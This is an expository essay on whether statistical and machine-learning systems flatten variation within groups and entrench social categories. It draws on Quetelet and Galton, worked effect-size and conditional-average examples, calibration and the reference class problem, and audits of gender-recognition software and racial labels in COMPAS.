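# Whether statistical and machine-learning systems encourage thinking in averages and erase nuance in social categories

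## The claim, and the statistics needed to judge it

Statistical and machine-learning systems, such as an insurer's risk formula, a face-recognition program or a chatbot, work from records of many people. Their output about one person depends on what was common or rare in those records. Critics charge that this encourages thinking in averages. They say the systems reduce people to the typical member of a group, sort them into a fixed list of groups, and make the groups seem natural. These groups are social categories, such as races, genders, classes or age groups, that institutions and individuals use to sort people and decide how to treat them.

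The charge combines problems that can occur separately. A system can produce a narrow picture of a group without anyone believing it. An institution can reduce a finely graded score to two crude classes. An accurate table of averages can still mislead its readers. The charge is therefore better split into four claims, any one of which could be true while the other three are false.

### Four claims and what would test them

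One claim is that systems flatten groups, meaning that they represent a group with less within-group variation (difference among its members) than it has. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, apply the word to language models, programs trained to continue text, that miss the differences between subgroups such as Black women and white women. Testing for flattening requires measuring variation both in the system's output and among the people it is supposed to represent, so Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per group from people and 100 from each model. A stereotyped-sounding answer is weak evidence by itself, because the group's members may agree on that question.

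Critics also claim that systems impose fixed categories. The evidence needed to judge this is mostly in design documents and data, which can show who chose the categories, whether people's own answers change from one form or decade to the next, and what happens to someone who fits no category. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) makes the historical version of this criticism, arguing that analysts treat race as a plain personal attribute when it is an unstable and ranked social status. A system can have this fault without reducing people to averages. For example, it might use a crude list of races and still preserve the full spread of incomes within each.

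The other two claims are about people. One is that people who use the output come to think that groups are uniform. Establishing this requires an experiment, not just an inspection of the model. Some people would see the output, others would see something else, and both would then estimate how much group members differ.

The last claim is about naturalisation, which means coming to see a category that people created as one given by nature. It is close to essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a fixed inner nature that explains what they are like. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that calling race or gender socially constructed means that historical events, social forces and political power created and shaped the category. Someone who naturalises race is therefore mistaken about where the category comes from, but may be right that it is real and affects people's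 lives. An experiment can test this claim too, by asking people whether they think the boundary is sharp, whether a person can leave the category, and whether it has always existed.

Some evidence suggests that seeing a group as uniform and seeing it as natural are separate beliefs. Kampourakis and Fux (2025), in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, describe a study in which the psychologist Nick Haslam and colleagues had 40 students rate social categories, from Catholics to movie buffs, on nine features that scholars had tied to essentialism. The ratings fell into two clusters. One included sharp boundaries, naturalness, permanence, stability over time and necessary features, and the other included uniformity, exclusivity, a shared underlying reality, and how much membership reveals about a person. The sample was small, but a later study of beliefs about women, Black people and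 gay men found the same two clusters, according to Gill and Mendes (2016), in *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority*.

Psychologists disagree about whether the definition of essentialism should include perceived uniformity. Gill and Mendes agree with David Hamilton that it should not, because people can think a group is uniform for ordinary reasons, such as a shared social background. Still, the two beliefs reinforce each other. Gill and Mendes describe an experiment by Hoffman and Hurst in which participants read about two invented peoples with identical personality traits, one made up mostly of city workers and the other mostly of child raisers. Participants still judged the child-raising people to be more communal, and did so more strongly when the experimenters had described the two peoples as different species.

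An opposing claim to all four is that the same methods reveal variation that older categories and human judgement had hidden. The simplest way to do this is disaggregation, or reporting a result separately for each group or subgroup instead of once for everyone. *Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (2025) presents a dataset that sorts language by both demographic group and 89 topics of discussion, so that an analyst always compares how groups talk about a particular topic. Its stated aim is to counter essentialist stereotypes, but sorting language this way does not in itself show that readers of the comparisons become less essentialist.

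A system can flatten social groups less than the source it replaces and still flatten them, so the choice of baseline matters. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) reports on more than 30,000 responses describing 240 Chinese social groups. Two language models gave far more varied descriptions than the completions that the search engine Baidu suggests based on people's queries. This comparison does not show whether the descriptions are as varied as the groups themselves, and the models also reused many of the same words for different groups of the same kind.

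### From the average man to the study of variation

The suspicion that statistics turns people into averages has a historical basis in the work of Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer who applied the mathematics of measurement error to people. When astronomers measure a star's position many times, the readings scatter in a bell-shaped curve, and the mean is the best estimate of the true position. Quetelet found similar curves in human measurements. According to *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015), he inferred in 1835 that the mean reflects a constant cause, while individual differences come from "accidental causes" that cancel out in large numbers.

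Averaging repeated measurements of a star's position estimates one true value, but a population has no single true height to estimate. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, a history of the concept of spread, treats the move from many observations of one object to observations of many individuals as a turning point. According to Armatte, Quetelet's social physics depended on treating the two kinds of mean as the same.

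Quetelet named the result *l'homme moyen*, the average man. Jahoda writes that he first considered it a fiction and later a genuine type that represented a tribe, a nation, a race or humanity. He also considered it an ideal. In a passage quoted in *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016), he wrote that if the average man were perfectly determined, whatever deviated from him would be "deformity and disease". The same book mentions a kinder reading, that this enthusiasm for averages extended the Enlightenment's belief in equality. Late in life Quetelet held that ten people were generally enough to establish a type, and he compared one Chinese man and one Chinese woman with one Belgian of each sex. Jahoda cites a biographer's explanation that a stroke in 1855 had weakened his powers. But using so few people follows from his premise, because if individuals are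 imperfect copies of a single original, a few of them are enough to identify it.

Critics of AI still cite Quetelet's average man. In a discussion of machine intelligence, *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) presents it as the standard case of a theory in which every departure from the average counts as undesirable.

Francis Galton (1822–1911), an English scientist, used Quetelet's curve to study the variation that Quetelet had treated as error. In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), he complained that statisticians seldom looked beyond the average, which he called "but a solitary fact". Knowing the spread as well as the average is enough to draw the whole curve. In *Memories of My Life*, Galton recalled realizing that the laws of heredity "were solely concerned with deviations". He had friends grow sweet peas from seeds sorted into seven sizes, and found that the offspring seeds departed from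 the average by only a third as much as their parents had. This work led to regression and correlation, which are tools for measuring how well one quantity predicts another. Statisticians have studied variation for well over a century, so the claim that statistics deals only with averages is historically wrong.

Galton understood overlapping curves better than almost anyone alive at the time, but that did not protect him from essentialism, and he went on treating races as types. In his lecture *Probability*, he explained that he had studied how faculties vary across a population while he waited for the public to be ready for eugenics, his programme for improving the human stock by influencing who has children. He favoured compulsion to keep people he classed as feeble-minded, habitually criminal or paupers from having children freely. He also ranked races, placing Black people at least two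 grades of ability below white people without any numerical data, as Jahoda notes, even while he granted that some Black people stood clearly above the white average.

### Two groups half a standard deviation apart

The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by their number, and it does not show how widely the scores vary. The variance and standard deviation measure that spread. The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. In a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The standard deviation inside one group measures its within-group variation. The between-group difference is the distance between two groups' averages. Dividing it by the within-group standard deviation gives Cohen's d, which can be used to compare gaps in height,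 income and test scores on one scale.

Suppose two equally large groups take a test. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the group means are 50 and 55, so d is 0.5. The overall mean is 52.5. Each group's mean is 2.5 points from it, so the between-group variance is 2.5 squared, or 6.25. The within-group variance is 10 squared, or 100, which makes the total variance 106.25. About 6% of that total is variance between the groups, and the other 94% is variance among people in the same group.

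Now draw one person at random from each group. On average the member of the higher group leads by 5 points, but the lead varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 100 + 100). The chance that it is above zero works out at 64%. In more than a third of pairs the person from the lower group wins. Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator* gives the general formulas for this probability and for the overlap of the two curves, and applying them to other gaps shows how slowly groups pull apart:

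| Gap between means, in standard deviations | Share of variance between groups | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher | Overlap of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 56% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 64% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 76% | 62% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 92% | 32% |

The table also helps illustrate flattening. Suppose a system reproduces both means exactly, 50 and 55, but gives each group a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10. The 5-point gap now equals a full standard deviation, so the share of variance between the groups rises from 6% to 20%, and a random member of the higher group has a higher value than a random member of the lower group 76% of the time. The system has made the groups look more distinct, and a check on averages alone would not detect it.

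The test result "Group A scores higher" is a correct report about two means. It is also what linguists call a generic, a statement about a kind of thing without "all", "most" or "some". People often overgeneralize generics to "all", as *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) notes in reviewing earlier research. So a reader may conclude that a particular member of A will outscore a particular member of B, which is false in 36% of pairs. In *Statistical essentialism* (2015), the philosopher Dan Hicks uses the title phrase for the inference from a pattern in a group to its "typical" members. Hicks simulated 200 people per group with the same gap of half a standard deviation, and noted that a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference more than 99% of the time. "Significant" here means that the gap between the means is unlikely to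 be a fluke of sampling, which does not show how many individuals fit the pattern.

The qualifier "on average" does not reliably prevent the error. In *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), people were told that one option in a fictional game did better on average, and they overestimated its 57% chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. Summaries can also omit the qualifier. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and the texts were not specifically about social groups, but dropping a limit on scope is the same step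 that turns a claim about a mean into a generic one.

A half-deviation gap can have large effects. If the pass mark on the same test is 70, 2.3% of the lower group pass and 6.7% of the higher group do, nearly three times the rate. An institution that selects only top scorers will therefore see a large disparity between the groups, even though the disparity between most pairs of individuals is small. These figures also don't show why the gap exists. Unequal schooling, a biased test and an inherited difference could each produce the same two curves, so the means alone can't justify an essentialist explanation.

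### How a classifier learns

Many of the disputed systems are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. The builders start with a list of labels and a set of past cases, each with one of those labels, such as photographs marked "woman" or "man", or loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". They convert each case into numbers, which the model combines, using adjustable weights, into a score for each label. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the recorded labels. The builders then test the model on labelled cases that were not used in training. Given a new case, the model returns scores, perhaps 0.6 for one label and 0.4 for the other, and the institution usually applies a cut-off to turn them into a single label. With a cut-off of 0.5, two people who score 0.51 and 0.99 for a label both receive it. Because the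 builders fix the list before training, a person whom none of the labels fits still receives one. High accuracy on the test cases means that the model's labels mostly match those given by whoever labelled the cases, whose categories may be open to challenge.

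## In what sense a prediction about a person is an average

A classifier's scores, before anyone applies a cut-off, usually estimate a conditional average, meaning the average outcome among people who share a given set of recorded attributes. Most models that predict an amount, such as next year's medical costs, also estimate a conditional average. Both kinds of model do this because of how they are trained.

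### Why training produces averages

If ten loan applicants have identical records, the model has to give all ten the same number. Suppose two later default, which the lender codes as 1, and eight repay, which it codes as 0. Under a common training rule, squared error, the penalty for each prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome. Predicting 0 for all ten gives an average penalty of 0.20, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Predicting 0.2, the average outcome of the ten, gives 0.16, the lowest possible.

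The same reasoning works for any group of identical records. If the group's average outcome is m and the prediction is c, the average penalty is the variance of the outcomes plus (m − c)². The variance doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c equals m. Doing this for every combination of attributes gives E[Y|X], the average of the outcome Y given the recorded attributes X.

A different penalty can change the best prediction. If the penalty were the plain distance between prediction and outcome, the best prediction would be the median, which is 0 for these ten, so the model would predict repayment for everyone, including the two who default. Log loss, the penalty builders normally use for classifiers, also gives 0.2.

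Real models only approximate E[Y|X]. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million combinations, and most datasets contain nobody with most of them. Models estimate the missing averages on the assumption that similar records have similar outcomes, so a score often summarises the outcomes of people whose records resemble the applicant's, with few or no exact matches.

An identity shows how much such averages leave out:

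Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. The first term on the right is the variance among people with the same record, averaged over all records. The second is the variance between the averages of different records. In the earlier example of two groups half a standard deviation apart, X contains only the group, and 106.25 = 100 + 6.25. Suppose the analyst also records hours of preparation, and these account for 40 of the 100 points of variance within groups. The sum becomes 60 + 46.25, so people in the same group with the same hours still differ, with a standard deviation of about 7.7. Recording more attributes can move variance from the first term to the second, but never from the second to the first. The average matches each person's outcome only when the first term is zero, meaning that everyone with the same record has the same outcome.

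Predictions therefore also vary less than people do. When the model's only input is the group, it predicts 50 for everyone in one group and 55 for everyone in the other. These predictions have a standard deviation of 2.5, compared with 10.3 for the actual scores. Someone who read the predictions as a description of the test takers would underestimate how much they differ, even though each prediction is as good as the data allow. This matters for synthetic respondents, because people do read their answers as a description of a population.

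### What a 20% risk score refers to

Under the standard definition, a risk score is calibrated if, among all the people who receive a score r, a share r has the outcome (Hu 2024, *Does calibration mean what they say it means*). Of 100 borrowers with a calibrated score of 20%, about 20 default. Calibration is a weak guarantee, because a lender with a 20% default rate could achieve it perfectly by giving every customer a score of 20%.

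Suppose 50 of those 100 borrowers have savings that the lender never recorded. Five of them default, and so do 15 of the other 50. The score of 20% matches the default rate for all 100, but the rates for the two halves are 10% and 30%. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 are under 30, and 10 of those 40 default, a rate of 25%. A 25-year-old with savings therefore belongs to groups with default rates of 20%, 10% and 25%. Philosophers call the question of which rate applies to this borrower the reference class problem.

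Hu uses the problem to challenge the common fairness argument that scores calibrated within each racial group "mean the same thing" for everyone. The argument depends on race being the right group to check, but people belong to many other groups. For any imperfect model, some group contains only the people it gets wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group.

In medicine, valid methods can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors (Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*). *On Individual Risk* (2014) uses the example of estimating the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. The estimate changes with the characteristics the analyst selects. Including all of Sam's characteristics does not solve the problem, because together they are unique to him, and a group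 of one has no death rate to look up.

Some philosophers conclude that there is no single correct figure for a person's risk. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability, even the odds on a die, depends on what someone chooses to take into account and how they turn that into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data about women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have used other categories. For Höltgen, such figures are useful because calibrated predictions add up to the number of events that will occur, though they don't show which ones. An insurer with thousands of customers needs little more than that total. A woman deciding about surgery can also use the figure as evidence, but she can't learn from it whether she will develop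 cancer.

Although probabilities depend on choices, some are better than others. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure one person's probability. But anyone with enough data can measure the average outcome in a large group and reject a model whose average prediction for that group does not match it.

### One line fitted to two patterns

People with identical records must get the same prediction, but a model can also average over people whose records differ. Suppose each extra weekly hour of tutoring goes with one more exam mark for 90% of pupils and one fewer for the other 10%, who are already short of sleep. Suppose also that the two groups have the same average and spread of tutoring hours, and the same average mark. A single straight line fitted to all the pupils by squared error then has a slope of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, the weighted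 average of the two groups' slopes.

For pupils one hour above the average, the line predicts 0.8 marks above the average. Pupils in the majority score 1 mark above it, so the prediction is off by 0.2 marks. Pupils in the minority score 1 mark below it, so the prediction is off by 1.8 marks and has the wrong sign. If nothing else affects the marks, the line still accounts for 64% of their variance, which would count as a strong result in much social research. An analyst might never notice the problem without calculating errors by subgroup.

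To recover both slopes, +1 and −1, the model has to let the slope differ by group, which statisticians call an interaction. If the analyst includes the group only as a term that shifts the line up or down for the minority, the slope stays at 0.8, because the groups have the same average mark.

If nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds of pupil, a more flexible model doesn't help. The true average for pupils one hour above the mean is 0.8, although no pupil has that result. Adding more pupils with the same recorded attributes would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. The analyst could still plot the individual errors, see two clumps, and infer that a second pattern exists, but not which pupils follow it.

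The example weakens the simplest version of the critics' argument. The single line misrepresents the minority because it ignores a category, and including that category restores the lost variation.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a more general result about merging people who could be told apart. In their model of admissions, an applicant's qualification depends only on their attributes, not on their group. One group is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the attributes that lead to high qualification. A simple rule ignores some attributes, sorts applicants into cells by the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average. They judge a rule by the average qualification of the people it admits and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. They show that for any simple rule that averages together applicants with different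 qualifications, a more complex rule does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at some rates.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it is always possible to find a cell containing either disadvantaged applicants who are better than its average or advantaged applicants who are worse, and to separate those applicants from the rest. Doing so improves the ranking on both measures.

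Their second result concerns the incentive to use group membership. They imagine a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose that among applicants with the same grades, a strong essay is worth 10 points, and that 40% of advantaged and 20% of disadvantaged applicants write one. If the groups are equally large, everyone now gets the average, 3 points. The college can predict better by giving advantaged applicants 4 points and disadvantaged applicants 2. Group membership didn't improve its predictions while it read the essays, but now it has a reason to count disadvantage against applicants, including those who wrote strong essays.

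Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in job callbacks widened after local rules stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Employers may have used race as a substitute for the missing information.

The theorem shows that a better complex rule exists, but not that any particular complex model is that rule, or that a college has the data to find it. Averages over very small cells are unreliable, which is why many learning methods are designed to stop dividing people before the cells get too small.

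### Whether profiling has left the average man behind

Quetelet's average man was a single average for a whole population, E[Y]. A profile built from hundreds of attributes is closer to E[Y|X], the average for people who share those attributes. Critics of data science disagree about how much difference this makes.

Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, describe profiling as a break with the average man. In their account, data mining compares each case with a changing set of correlations that no average can sum up, and it seems able to take in what is most particular about a person. But they do not think this amounts to real individuality. They call the individualisation of statistics "apparent", and describe personalised marketing as a very fine segmentation of the market. Their example is an airline website that quotes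 180 euros for a flight from Brussels to Pisa, then 230 euros when the visitor returns after comparing prices elsewhere. The site has assigned the visitor the profile of a captive traveller, and a visitor who switches to a different computer with a different internet address is quoted the original price.

Rouvroy and Berns do not name the airline, so their story illustrates the practice but is not evidence of how common it is. If the site raises the price because returning visitors tend to pay more, the profile it relies on is a conditional average for returning visitors. Rouvroy and Berns are right that no single average serves as the norm for everybody, but their stronger claim, that profiles cannot be reduced to any average, does not hold for models trained as described above.

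Some sociologists argue that machine learning spread partly because rules based on a few criteria, such as occupation or marital status, could not cover the variety of individual cases, and because people increasingly contested the criteria. Lenders, for instance, can now use purchases, phone records and movements as well as a short list of personal details. If they are right, machine learning was partly a response to the crudeness of social categories. They also argue that when a decision no longer rests on named categories, rejected applicants find it harder to say which population they belong to, and so harder to show that the system treats that population unfairly.

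McQuillan, in *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, objects to the authority people give to patterns found in data. Neoplatonism is a philosophical tradition that regards the visible world as an imperfect copy of a perfect order, which mathematics helps people to reach. McQuillan argues that data science revives this attitude, making hidden mathematical patterns seem more real than the experience of the people measured. He concedes that data science does not itself claim to find causes, or need to claim that its order is superior, because it gains its authority by looking like science. His criticism is therefore mostly of institutions and readers. In one of his examples, a Chicago police spokesperson defended a list that targeted Black suspects by saying that an algorithm had produced it. This shows that the attitude exists, but not how widespread it is.

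The statistics don't support the attitude. A score of 20% summarizes other people with similar records, so a borrower who repays after getting that score has not departed from a truer version of himself. But statisticians call the gap between a prediction and an outcome an "error", which makes it easy to repeat Quetelet's mistake.

In the essay *Machine Demons*, the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra (2026) contrasts two ideals of science. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knew the position of every particle and the forces on it, and could compute the whole future. The philosopher Auguste Comte wanted social science to find stable regularities without looking for ultimate causes. Pardo-Guerra argues that machine learning finds regularities of Comte's kind, but researchers describe them in Laplace's language. For example, a model may predict incarceration rates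 from neighbourhood characteristics, and the researcher writes as though those characteristics were forces. He calls such patterns a twenty-first-century *homme moyen*, because they are stable and reproducible but explain nothing until someone connects them to a theory. Comte had a similar complaint about Quetelet, and coined the word "sociology" to keep his own project separate.

Rouvroy and Berns ask whether one norm applies to everyone, while Pardo-Guerra asks whether a pattern explains anything, so their views only seem to conflict. A very detailed profile can rely on no universal norm and still explain nothing. In the tutoring example, even the correct slopes of +1 and −1 would not show whether tutoring changes anyone's marks.

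### Two applicants with identical records

If every score describes a group, a lender that relies on scores may seem to wrong all its applicants. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) sets out the objection that if people have a right to be treated as individuals, and inferring things about them from generalisations about groups violates that right, then algorithmic decision systems violate it by design.

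A duty this broad would condemn acts that aren't wrong. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and turns to someone in a uniform because she expects employees to help. The child does nothing wrong, though she judges a stranger entirely by apparent group membership.

Philosophers have therefore proposed narrower duties. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version requires a decision-maker to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Munch and Knudsen quote and criticise it in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's duty turns a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into a general demand to be careful with evidence. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he bases the duty on respect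 for autonomy instead, and says explicitly that it does not require anyone to give up generalising.

Suppose two people apply for the same loan with the same income, debts and repayment history. Both get a score of 20%, and the lender refuses both, although one would default and the other would repay. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the lender has treated both as individuals if it used all the relevant information it could reasonably have obtained. If it skipped a short phone call that would have revealed that one of them had just lost a job, it treated neither as an individual, even though the call would have changed nothing for the other.

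Suppose a second lender also arrives at 20%, but from the default rates of the applicants' neighbours. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, this lender is at fault if it could easily have looked at the applicants' own histories. Eidelson's account suggests a further complaint, that the lender treats the neighbours' behaviour as settling what the applicants will choose to do. Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is quite the right idea, since wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy without obviously ignoring their individuality. They would have the lender pay attention to the applicants' agency, meaning what the applicants believe, want and intend. On all of these accounts, refusing the applicant who would have repaid does not by itself prove a failure to treat that person as an individual, because no duty can require a lender to act on a difference it has no reasonable way of finding.

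In criminal law the person being judged has more at stake. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. This permits statistical prediction as long as people can anticipate which facts about them will count and act accordingly. Courts have sometimes demanded more. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) cites *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. The remedy gave judges more discretion.

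A judge with discretion who treats a clean record as a reason for leniency is still generalising about people with clean records. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, cited in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), holds that every assessment of a person involves some generalisation, and *Differences that Make a Difference* calls profiling a universal feature of human thinking. People can also pick a worse reference class than a formula would. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) recounts how a woman at a club inferred a man's role there from the race of the club's attendants, when his clothes would have been a better guide. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to such cases, because a stereotype also treats people alike when they could be told apart.

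A human judge, unlike a fixed formula, can ask a question that isn't on the form. The answer adds an attribute to the record and narrows the group the person is compared with, but the judge still has to interpret it through experience of other people. These points concern the form that judgement takes. Whether a particular judge divides people more finely than a particular model does depends on what information each has about the person and how well each uses it.

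## How fixed social categories enter a system and persist

A classifier can return only the labels its builders chose. Software that guesses people's gender from photographs shows what can go wrong when people choose those labels, apply them to the training examples and act on the software's guesses.

### A gender label from the list to the decision

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two values, 72.4% treated it as something a person cannot change, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of visible anatomy. The second figure is lower than the first mainly because many papers never discussed whether gender can change. Some papers relied on beards or lipstick rather than anatomy.

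Annotators bring assumptions of their own to the training examples they label, and a model trained on those labels learns the same assumptions. One team found a photograph tagged as female and wrote that they suspected it showed "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they did not consider that the person might be transgender.

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) studied ten commercial services that developers can build into their own products. Eight of them returned a gender, always from only two options. Most used "male" and "female". Clarifai called its classifier "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which describes how someone looks rather than who they are. In one test, Clarifai gave a photograph of a young woman a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. Three of the eight services returned no score with the label, so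 a developer using one of them could not tell a near tie from a clear case.

The technology did not require two mutually exclusive gender options. Several of the same companies also sold image-labelling tools that assessed each label separately, so a picture did not have to be assigned one of two genders. These tools often gave one picture labels as different as "boy" and "daughter", and the results could be absurd.

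On International Women's Day in 2019, ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. Researchers have proposed billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women, and bathroom sensors that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in. Keyes also found 12 social science studies that relied on gender recognition software, mostly to study behaviour on social networks, and none mentioned its assumptions about gender. In one of them, the software recognised as female only 82% of the Twitter users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mom".

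### Missing categories, wrong assignments and unnecessary questions

A system can fail in three different ways, though critics often describe them all as misclassification. Its list may lack a category that someone belongs to. It may have the right category but assign the person to another one. Or it may infer a person's category when nobody should be inferring it.

Scheuerman and colleagues tested how four services classified gender in 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had added to their own posts. On average, the services correctly labelled 98.3% of the #woman photographs and 97.6% of the #man photographs, compared with 87.3% for #transwoman and 70.5% for #transman. For #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, the figure was 0%, because neither "male" nor "female" could be right.

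That 0% results from a missing category, so no amount of extra training data would raise it. Average accuracy is about 98% over #woman and #man, but about 51% over all seven hashtags. The lower figure reflects a sample with equal numbers for each hashtag, and it would be much higher for the general public. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this kind of error entirely if its photographs carried only the two labels the classifier uses.

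The classifiers could have labeled trans men correctly, since "male" was on the list, but their accuracy ranged from 61.7% for Amazon to 76.0% for Clarifai. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their models on few photographs of trans people, which is plausible, though they could not inspect the training data. The hashtags are also an imperfect standard, because some people who post under #man are trans, and trans men who use #transman may look different from those who don't.

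More varied photographs might correct many of these assignments. Keyes accepts that researchers have built systems that include trans people, but still rejects the technology. Keyes argues that being trans shows that people's knowledge of their own gender takes priority over what others assign to them, so a system that assigns gender without asking contradicts this even when its answer is right. Keyes wants designers to ask whether a product needs to depend on gender, and whether gender is really what they want to know. For example, an advertiser selling dresses wants to find people interested in dresses, and their browsing history is better evidence of that than their faces.

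Whether to ask the question depends on the use, so this fault is harder to establish than the other two. The Berlin operator wanted to know riders' gender, but its machines could have had a button for riders to indicate it. A historian counting women in old newspaper photographs can't ask them, and the count doesn't affect them. Keyes's advice to avoid the technology altogether is less convincing there, although the count would still have only two categories. Scheuerman and colleagues also note that a correct label might please someone. One trans woman who wrote of distress about her gender received the labels "lady" and "girl". But every service also classified a genderqueer person as female, even though their caption told readers, in capitals, not to use "girl" or "she".

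Some suppliers have since stopped inferring gender from images, rather than adding more genders. In February 2020 Google told developers that its image-labelling tool would return "person" in place of "man" or "woman". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its face service's estimates of gender, age and emotion.

### Who decides a person's race

Removing a racial label makes it harder for institutions to detect discrimination. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The program did not use race as an input. ProPublica could make the comparison only because the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had recorded each defendant's race.

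Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the journalists how the office had decided, and he did not know. The office's list of races resembled that of the US census, except that it counted Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity. Some police forces record race from what people say, others from state records or from what an officer sees. A sociologist told Hanna and colleagues that the race listed for one person can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

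Unreliable labels don't by themselves refute ProPublica's finding. Random mistakes by clerks would usually make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true disparity would be larger. Systematic mistakes could make the disparity look larger or smaller than it is. For example, officers might be quicker to record someone as Black if they already had a criminal record.

More broadly, Hanna and colleagues criticize fairness researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute of a person rather than a relationship between people and institutions. A researcher studying how strangers discriminate, for example, needs to know what race the strangers perceive, which may differ from the race a person reports on a form. They note that *Gender Shades*, an audit of face-analysis software, compared faces by skin tone because racial labels were unstable. They still want researchers to measure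 race, but to explain how and why they did so.

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argue that designers face a dilemma. If a system ignores race, it will learn racial inequality from other data, and nobody will measure the result. If it uses race, it treats a status that society imposed on people as a trait they possess, which helps entrench the label.

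They propose that an algorithm should find "race-like" groups without racial labels. It would start with facts that lead people to assign race, such as appearance, class and national origin. It would add these up for the residents of each neighbourhood and find the combination that differs most between neighbourhoods, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each resident would then get a score on that combination, and a cut-off would divide them into groups. Designers would use those groups in place of race when adjusting a system for fairness. If a city's neighbourhoods differed mostly by national origin and class, the groups would reflect those differences, regardless of the residents' census categories.

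Benthall and Haynes did not build or test this, and they identify a serious risk. If the groups did not match the races people recognise, a system could treat the groups equally and still leave racial inequality unchanged. They add that a mismatch might instead expose a form of discrimination nobody had named.

Hanna and colleagues also object that race affects people's lives whether or not an analyst replaces it, and that the divisions that matter in housing may differ from those that matter in a courtroom. They add that people would interpret race-like groups as races, much as customers of DNA-testing companies interpret genetic ancestry as race despite geneticists' warnings. This objection is the most damaging, because the proposal was meant to avoid entrenching race. Someone would also have to encode people's appearance, perhaps from photographs, which would bring back many of the problems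 of gender recognition.

Benthall and Haynes also suggest, more modestly, that every racial label in a dataset should come with a note of who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances. Researchers could have used such notes to answer the question about Broward County.

The evidence is stronger for one side of the dilemma than for the other. COMPAS shows that a system without racial inputs can make racially unequal errors, and that finding those errors requires racial labels. The other side is the claim that using racial labels, even to reduce unfairness, entrenches them. Whether it does depends on how people respond, and Benthall and Haynes support the claim with history and sociological theory but no experiment.

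### Whether better labels would be enough

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 works on the harms of algorithms and calls one of these harms "reifying essentialist social categories". It occurs when a system assigns people to social groups by narrow, socially constructed criteria, which reinforces the perception that human differences are inherent, unchanging and natural. The paper lists this harm separately from denying people the chance to identify themselves.

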